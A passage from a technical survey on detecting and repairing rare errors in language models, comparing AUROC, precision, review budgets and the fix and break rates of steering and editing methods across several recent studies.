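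The other two datasets consist of freely written answers. On one, two probes trained on labeled examples scored about 0.91, while methods that didn't use labels did about as well as guessing. On the other, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed one of the two successful probes, but the other dates from 2023 and did equally well, so much of the apparent progress since then may have come from the tests rather than from better methods.

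A probe with a high AUROC may also add little to what the output already reveals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the difference directly:

added value = AUROC with output and internal activity − AUROC with output alone.

The output score combined the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated runs. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding internal activity raised AUROC from 0.820 to 0.849 for a Qwen model. For a Llama model, which usually explained its choice, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.808 when the output score included the explanation.

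In another task, the models had to give the catalog number of a software weakness or an attack technique, and an answer counted as an error if the number didn't exist. On Qwen, a probe alone had an AUROC of 0.944, usually a strong result, but the output score alone had 0.989, and adding the probe raised that by only 0.0016. In the main test, the same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so the output score's high AUROC may partly reflect memorization of which numbers were fake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how well the score would work on numbers that weren't in the training data.

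A model's internal activity can be a better indicator of error than its stated confidence. In one solution from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model used 30 as the number of days in a week and rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while a probe of its internal activity gave the solution an error score of 0.932. But on science questions, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 when trained on mathematics, and 0.63 to 0.69 when trained on the science questions themselves. The paper's subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

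### From AUROC to precision

The usefulness of a score for finding rare errors depends heavily on its precision, the share of flagged answers that really are errors. In Zhao and colleagues' Boolean data, 0.2% of steps were wrong. With the cutoff set low enough to catch 95% of these errors, the classifier also flagged 79.17% of the correct steps. In 100,000 steps,

errors caught = 200 × 0.95 = 190

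correct steps flagged = 99,800 × 0.7917 ≈ 79,000

precision = 190 / (190 + 79,000) ≈ 0.24%.

A reviewer would have to read about 417 flagged steps to find one error, compared with 500 steps chosen at random. Of the about 20,800 steps that the classifier did not flag, only 10 are wrong, a rate of 0.05%. A reviewer can therefore use the score to rule out about a fifth of the steps with some confidence, but it helps very little in finding the errors.

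For any score and cutoff,

precision = c × b / [c × b + f × (1 − b)],

where b is the base rate (the share of all answers that are errors), c is the share of errors caught and f is the share of correct answers flagged. The next table applies this formula to the three tasks. The last column shows what precision would be if half of the steps were errors.

| Task | Base rate | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors | Flags per 100,000 steps | Precision | Precision if half were errors |
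|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 79.17% | 79,200 | 0.24% | 55% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 37.09% | 37,800 | 3.0% | 72% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 79.61% | 80,600 | 7.8% | 54% |

The classifier's AUROC was lowest on GSM8K, but its precision was highest there, only because errors were more common. The last column also shows why results from balanced test sets, such as those of Huang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, don't apply directly to rare errors. Suppose a score catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers. Its precision is 90% on a balanced set, but about 8% when the model errs on 1 answer in 100. To reach 50% precision at that error rate, it could flag at most 0.9% of correct answers.

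Precision usually improves when the target is to catch fewer than 95% of errors. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is roughly the average precision over all possible targets, and for random guessing it equals the base rate. The AUPR on arithmetic was 28.9%, about 24 times the base rate, so errors made up a much larger share of the highest-scoring steps than the 3.0% in the table. On Boolean logic it was only 0.97%, and that figure is uncertain because the test set contained only about 50 errors.

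AUROC and AUPR average performance over many cutoffs, so neither replaces a count of false alarms at the cutoff people will use. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer in the esophagus, makes the same point. It cites recent work that found neither measure always preferable when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

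### Tests at realistic error rates

Several studies from 2026 keep errors at their natural rate. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect mistakes in tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software. They gave 18 models the same 750 tasks and excluded models that got a fifth or more wrong. The remaining models had error rates of about 9% to 16%. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. But to catch 90% of the errors, probes also had to flag about 34% of correct calls on average for the largest models, and 50% to 60% for models with around 8 billion parameters.

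For a large model that gets 10% of its calls wrong, this implies a precision of about 23%. If the model got only 1% wrong and the probe worked equally well, precision would fall to 2.6%. Each result is also based on only about 20 to 37 errors, with 30% of the calls held out for testing.

The probes often detected kinds of error that they had not been trained on. Yeats and colleagues trained some of them on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, then tested them on invented tool names, unnecessary calls and arguments of the wrong type. AUROC was above 0.75 for many models. This suggests that developers could train probes on common tool-calling errors to detect rarer ones, although they would need to check that this works, since the probes trained on mathematics questions failed to transfer to science questions.

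*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) used a model's internal activity to find the token at which a hallucination begins. Only 2.4% of tokens were such starting points. AUROC was about 0.90, but AUPR was 0.362. Although this AUPR is 15 times what guessing would achieve, most flags at a typical cutoff are still false alarms.

A fixed cutoff can also miss most of the errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested probes that estimate whether a solution is correct. When it counted every solution scoring at least 0.5 as correct, the probes missed 47% to 82% of the wrong solutions, depending on the model and the kind of failure.

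Scores based only on text can also produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for detecting invented references, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% when 2% of references were false, so about 24 of every 25 flags were wrong. A tool that flagged fewer correct references could have higher precision, even if it caught fewer false ones.

*HalluPeer* (2026) shows that catching the last few errors can add many false alarms. People found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers. A Qwen model fine-tuned for the task flagged 272 reviews, including all 20. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 and flagged only 0.3% of the other reviews, or about 3. Finding the last three hallucinations added about 250 false alarms. That could be worthwhile if missing a hallucination would do serious harm, since checking 272 reviews is still much less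 work than checking all 1,161. But catching 20 out of 20 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

### Ranking answers for review

Low precision matters less if people can check only a fixed number of answers. They can then rank the answers by score and check from the top, without choosing a cutoff. The relevant measure is how many errors they find among the answers they check, and AUROC can be a misleading guide to that number.

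Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers, and reviewers can check the 500 answers that a score ranks as riskiest. Score A ranks half of the errors at the very top and scatters the other half at random. Score B spreads all the errors evenly through the riskier half of its ranking. Both scores have an AUROC of about 0.75, but reviewers find about 52 errors with score A and only about 10 with score B.

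Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove a general version of this point:

average share of errors caught over all budgets = b / 2 + (1 − b) × AUROC.

When the base rate b is small, this average is almost the same as the AUROC. It gives a budget of 80% of answers as much weight as a budget of 5%, even though few people could afford to check 80%. They also relate the errors caught to the error rate among answers that nobody checks:

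remaining error rate = b × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers checked).

In the example, the remaining error rate is about 0.5% with score A and 0.95% with score B. Checking answers at random would leave it at 1%.

One study compared two scores taken as a model judged whether its own solution to a mathematics problem was correct. One score was the probability the model gave to "yes", and the other came from a probe on its attention heads. The study tested three open models on two sets of problems. In all six combinations, reviewers checking 5% of answers would have found more errors with the probe than with the probability of "yes". The share of errors found was higher by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. In one combination, it was 9.3 points higher even though a statistical test could not establish a difference in AUROC between the two scores.

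This is some of the best evidence that internal activity has practical value, because the comparison uses a realistic budget and a reasonably strong output score. But the probe needs labeled errors from the same kind of problem. Its AUROC fell for every model when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other, although they also changed the models' numerical precision and the maximum answer length. They also note that the probe may detect whether the model internally represents its answer as correct, rather than whether the answer is correct. If so, it would miss errors that leave no sign in the model's internal activity.

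*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks English translations from Pali by their risk of error. A panel of language models found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 translations ranked riskiest, compared with an estimated 2.9% of the whole collection. These 500 make up about 1% of the collection and contain about 10% of its major errors. If a translator has time for only 500 checks, it makes sense to start with these, but about 90% of the major errors will remain unchecked.

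Ranking can also help researchers collect rare errors to study. At the 1.2% error rate in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic data, finding 100 errors takes about 8,300 random checks. At a precision of 29%, it takes about 350 checks of top-ranked answers. This collection will overrepresent the kinds of errors that the score detects easily, so researchers should add some errors found by random checking before drawing conclusions about causes.

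A developer can have the model solve the problems with suspicious answers several more times and take the most common answer, instead of sending them to people. Gulati and Wunder tried this on GSM8K with the 10% of problems that the probe ranked as riskiest. Accuracy improved more than when they chose the same number of problems at random, but the probe did better than the model's own judgment only for the model with worse judgment. The benefit also depends on the type of error. Taking the most common answer usually corrects an error that the model makes in only a few attempts at a problem, but not one that it makes consistently on a few problems, however accurately the score has identified it.

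## Repairing the error as a test of the explanation

A repair based on an explanation changes the supposed cause of the error inside the model. If the explanation is right, the change should fix the errors the explanation covers and leave correct answers unchanged. Taking the most common of several answers can also correct an error, but it doesn't require knowing what caused it.

### Fix rates and break rates

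Two rates describe how well a repair works. The fix rate is the share of errors that become correct, and the break rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong. If the model's error rate is e,

change in accuracy = e × fix rate − (1 − e) × break rate.

*HalluPrism* (2026) points out that when a model is right more than half of the time, lowering the break rate by one point helps more than raising the fix rate by one point. For a model that is right 99% of the time, it helps 99 times as much. A repair improves accuracy only if the error rate is above

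break-even error rate = break rate / (fix rate + break rate).

A high fix rate is weak evidence for an explanation, because a strong enough push can change an output without touching its cause. Suppose a researcher steers a model by adding a direction d, multiplied by a strength s, to its final state. Leaving aside rescaling,

new logit difference = old logit difference + s × d · (u for the right token − u for the wrong token).

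The dot product is positive for half of all random directions, and for those a large enough s will put the right token ahead of the wrong one. Setting a last-layer multiplication feature to zero is similar to such a push. It is a much more specific change to give the restored heads in the IOI circuit the activity they would have had with a different object.

As with edits to a prompt, testing a repair on an error that is rare across samples means comparing error rates over many runs.

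### A web agent that names missing page elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to explain and repair an LLM agent's failure on live websites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site. At each step, the prompt listed the available actions and the model had to choose one. Over 300 task attempts, the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of those actions named page elements that were not on the list. On CarMax, for example, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't include.

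The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's output weights to its state at an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model favors at that point. Before a bad action, the later layers often favored words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". This suggests that the model had settled on a plausible strategy that didn't fit the page. A probe predicted bad actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything.

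They then turned the weights of such a probe into a steering direction and pushed the model's state toward the "valid" side. This worked best in layer 17, at the point where the model starts to name the page element.

| Steering strength | Bad actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% |

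The percentages are consistent with a test on 41 bad actions and 129 valid ones, which would mean that strength 40 fixed 35 of the bad actions and broke 9 of the valid ones. This was also the best result from the 30 settings tried. More importantly, an action counted as fixed if it was on the list, even if it didn't help with the task. An agent that always clicked the first link on the list would have a fix rate of 100% and a break rate of zero.

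Attempts to find the parts responsible were much less successful. The best combination of changes tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of bad actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. Amplifying a single MLP could make a valid action invalid, but the result did not resemble the model's natural errors. One change produced "VA R-1000000000" and more zeros, while a typical natural error was "Search make, model, or keyword". These parts therefore fail both the repair test and the reproduction test.

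The relevant part of the prompt also varied. Adding noise to the list of actions often changed the model's choice, but in half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could recover the name from its history.

A further test makes it doubtful that the steering direction represents the cause. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from the JSON data format to a numbered list, the same steering fixed only 58.1% of bad actions and still broke 7.0% of valid ones. If the direction represented a general tendency to invent page elements, changing the layout should not remove a third of the effect.

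They also tried to build the matched pairs that activation patching needs, with one valid action and one bad action in nearly identical situations. They took the model's valid action off the list and reran the step. The model named a missing element in only 38% of cases. At the next step, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, so the runs were no longer comparable.

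### The same repair when errors are rare

Steering looks very useful at this experiment's error rate of 32.6%. In 1,000 actions, steering every action at strength 40 fixes about 277 errors and breaks about 47 valid actions. If the error rate were 1% and steering fixed the same share of errors and broke the same share of valid actions, it would fix 8 or 9 errors and break about 69 valid actions. With those shares unchanged, steering fixes more actions than it breaks only when the error rate is above 7.6%.

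Weaker steering, at strength 10, could still break more actions than it fixes. It would fix about 4 of the 10 errors. It broke none of 129 valid actions, but that result is compatible with a break rate of up to 2.3%, which would mean about 23 broken actions.

Another option is to steer only the actions that a detector flags. If the detector flags a share c of errors and a share f of correct answers,

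share of all answers fixed = e × c × fix rate

share of all answers broken = (1 − e) × f × break rate.

At a 1% error rate, the web-agent repair does more good than harm only if the share of errors the detector flags is at least 8.2 times the share of valid actions it flags. A detector that catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of valid actions is just good enough, with 7.7 fixes and 6.9 breaks per 1,000 actions. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 usually isn't good enough. If its scores for errors and valid actions follow normal distributions of equal width, it catches only about 46% of errors when it flags 10% of valid actions, and the repair fixes about 4 actions and breaks about 7 per 1,000.

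This calculation assumes that the repair is no more likely to break flagged correct answers than other correct answers. It may well be more likely to, because a detector flags the correct answers that most resemble errors. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) studies models that have to decide whether to answer a request, use a tool, ask for more information or decline. Li and Li used a classifier to pick out prompts that seemed likely to lead to a particular wrong decision, and steered the model only on those.

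In Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier flagged 200 wrong decisions and 93 correct ones. Steering corrected 107 of the wrong decisions, changed 46 into a different wrong decision and left 47 as they were. It also made 52 of the 93 correct decisions wrong, and more than half still broke when Li and Li required the classifier to be much more confident. The net gain of 55 was possible only because the model was wrong on about half of the test prompts. Over the whole test, the repair fixed about 38% of errors and broke about 20% of correct decisions. At those rates, a model with a 1% error rate would have about 4 errors fixed and 195 correct decisions broken per 1,000 decisions.

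Such projections are rough. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) warns that rates measured on one mix of cases can give wrong predictions for another, and a better model's few errors may be easier or harder to fix than a weaker model's many. Steering more often doesn't seem to help. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), repeated steering changed more answers to arithmetic problems but mainly increased the number that got worse.

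### Missed hazards in clinical triage

A model's internal activity can contain the right answer even when nobody can get the model to use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 patient cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the rest were real messages from a health program. Three physicians judged that 144 cases described a hazard requiring action. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of these, and Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 medical concepts, detected 51.

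A probe of Qwen's internal activity distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. This probably overstates how much information about hazards the activity contained. Two thirds of the physician's cases were hazards, compared with 6% of the real messages, so a probe that detected only where a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The gap between 0.83 and 0.982 suggests that the activity also contained information about the hazards themselves.

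The researchers tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards. The first overwrote the 20 concepts in Steerling-8B most associated with each type of hazard. The second set 20 sparse autoencoder features in Qwen to their average level in detected hazards. The third, a form of activation patching, added the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the model's state in layer 22. The fourth added almost the same difference, called the "truthfulness separator vector", in layer 23. The last two are so similar that they hardly count as independent tests.

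| Change | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
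| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

(The figures for Steerling-8B cover only the cases that the physician wrote.)

The concept results count against the idea that these concepts control the answer. Switching hazard concepts off should make a model miss more hazards, yet of the five levels tested, this one corrected the most errors, and changing random concepts corrected even more. Basu and colleagues also found 3,695 autoencoder features that were significantly associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect on any detection. They suggest that later layers compensated.

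The truthfulness vector worked best at strength 10, though it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, the vector had a net gain of 10 cases and the random direction had a net loss of 6, so the vector's effect probably doesn't come only from disturbing the model.

But the table counts damage only among hazards that the model had detected. A model that recommended urgent care to every patient would correct all 79 missed hazards and lose none of the 65 already detected. To judge the repair, we also need to know how many of the 216 harmless cases that Qwen had handled correctly became false alarms. False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, because harmless messages greatly outnumber hazards.

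Many of the apparent errors were scoring mistakes. The program that scored the answers looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" but missed others such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's baseline rose from 65 detected hazards to 105, so about half of the 79 apparent misses came from the scoring. Basu and colleagues argue that the fault affects answers with and without steering equally. But steering could have appeared to correct a case just by rewording advice that was already right. The study gives good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a repair, but its counts of corrected errors are unreliable.

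### Editing a single prediction

Researchers can nearly always find some change that fixes one chosen error. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry showed this in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) for an image classifier with 22,720 filters, small components that each detect a visual pattern. For each image, they switched off a random 5% of the filters and recorded the correct class's margin, repeating this 100,000 times. They then fitted the same kind of formula as a datamodel, with a weight for each filter instead of each training image. To repair an error, they switched off the filters whose weights were most negative for that image compared with a sample of other images. Switching off three filters corrected one answer from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen".

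Shah and colleagues could fix every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set this way, one at a time, with a median loss of accuracy of at most 0.2%. The set has 50,000 images, so a repair that lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points causes about 100 additional errors. They presented the edits as a test of their attribution method and expected other ways of editing to work better.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, repair one failure at a time in models that write code. Their errors come from changes in software libraries. For example, a model may keep passing a setting called `loop` to a function that no longer accepts it. Given the correct program, the method finds each token where the model prefers something else or only narrowly prefers the right one. It then scores every MLP neuron:

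score = sum over those tokens of |activity of the neuron × its direct effect on the logit difference per unit of activity|.

The method changes the output weights of the highest-scoring neurons by solving a small set of linear equations, which takes 2.7 seconds per repair on average. Across three models and two programming languages, 66.7% of the repaired models' first attempts passed the tests, compared with 20.1% without repair and 48.4% with the best earlier method. The test prompts used different wording from the repair prompts and left out the description of the new interface. Side effects on unrelated code were small in the two larger models and greater in the smallest.

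The repair works, but its success does not explain the error. Gu and colleagues compared the neurons that failure attribution ranked highest with those best suited to repair. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.15 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. A repair can therefore work well in neurons that attribution would not have identified as a source of the error.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when they tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful. Probes had picked out 16 of its 1,024 attention heads as most closely related to truthfulness. Ordinary steering worked much better on these heads than on 16 random ones, which seems like strong evidence that the probes had found the right place. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well, and both sets came close to the results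 of fine-tuning the model without restricting the change to particular heads. When they edited single heads, 5 of 24 chosen at random worked just as well, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

An edit in the suspected place should be compared with an edit elsewhere that has been optimized just as much, not with a crude one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited part was necessary or the best one to change. People can also find a fix by chance. In a small user study in *From Attribution to Action* (2026), one participant needed four attempts at steering to correct a classifier error caused by misleading text, and had identified neither the problem nor the responsible component.

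### Repairs that target particular errors

*RESCUE* looks for an "error circuit", a small set of MLP units that can be switched off to correct wrong answers while preserving right ones. It first searches for units that make corrected solutions more likely when switched off, then refines the set by letting the altered model write its own solutions and rewarding good ones. Finally, it fine-tunes only those units' weights. On mathematics problems that a model had mostly failed, tuning 1.40% of the units raised accuracy from 6.0% to 75.5%. Across all repairs, the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight other benchmarks.

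The location of the units explains only part of this success. On the full GSM8K benchmark, accuracy rose from 80% to 91%, but ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't require finding a circuit, came within 3 points of that. Side effects would also matter more for rare errors. A model with a 1% error rate makes 10 errors per 1,000 answers, and losing 0.6% of its right answers would add about 6.

*Fragile Reasoning* predicts that failures whose cause seems concentrated in a few layers will be easier to fix than those whose cause seems distributed across many layers or entangled with other computations. In its test, fine-tuning three layers of Llama-3, whose failures seemed concentrated, fixed 11.3% of them. The best results were about 7% for Qwen's entangled failures and 5.2% for Mistral's distributed ones. The order fits the prediction, but with only one model of each kind, other differences between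 the models could also explain it.

Li and Li's most successful repair shows how much the choice of control matters. Qwen3-8B sometimes used a tool when it should have declined. Steering corrected 38 of 87 such errors and broke none of 211 correct decisions, though it was applied to only 6 of those. None of 59 random directions of the same strength corrected more than 8. That rules out a general disturbance as the explanation. But adjusting the output scores directly corrected 37 errors, almost as many, so the repair gives little reason to think that the steering direction captured the cause. (In Mistral-7B, random directions did better on average than the chosen one.)

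*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) contains the most convincing test of whether a repair is specific to a cause. Llama 3.1 8B read hospital discharge summaries and said whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. Changing only the word for the patient's gender, which was irrelevant to these diagnoses, changed the answer in 53.5% of cases for hypertension and 9.7% for gout.

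Their method uses the logit lens to track the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores across layers. If the same answer scores higher at an early layer and the last layer, and its lead has grown enough, the method pushes the output further toward that answer. If "yes" scores higher at both layers but its lead has not grown enough, the method pushes toward "no". Otherwise it does nothing. It fixed 17.7% of errors and broke 1.3% of correct answers. When the researchers applied the correction to every document, the share of correct "yes" answers it broke rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

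The method has no information about which errors depend on gender, but it fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed and only 4.9% of those that didn't. The first kind might be easier to fix, so Sakib and colleagues also pushed every error uniformly toward the right answer. This fixed 13.7% of the gender-dependent errors and 14.8% of the others, so ease of correction doesn't explain the difference. The repair acts mainly on errors caused by the gender word, but it doesn't identify the internal parts of the model through which the word has its effect.

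Even this selective repair would work poorly on rare errors. The table applies three models' measured rates to 1,000 answers, 10 of which are wrong.

| Model | Fix rate | Break rate | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.3% | 0.2% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Qwen3 8B is the only model for which the repair fixes slightly more answers than it breaks, and rounding could reverse that result. If the break rate were 0.24% instead of 0.20%, the repair would break 2.4 correct answers for every 2.2 errors it fixed.
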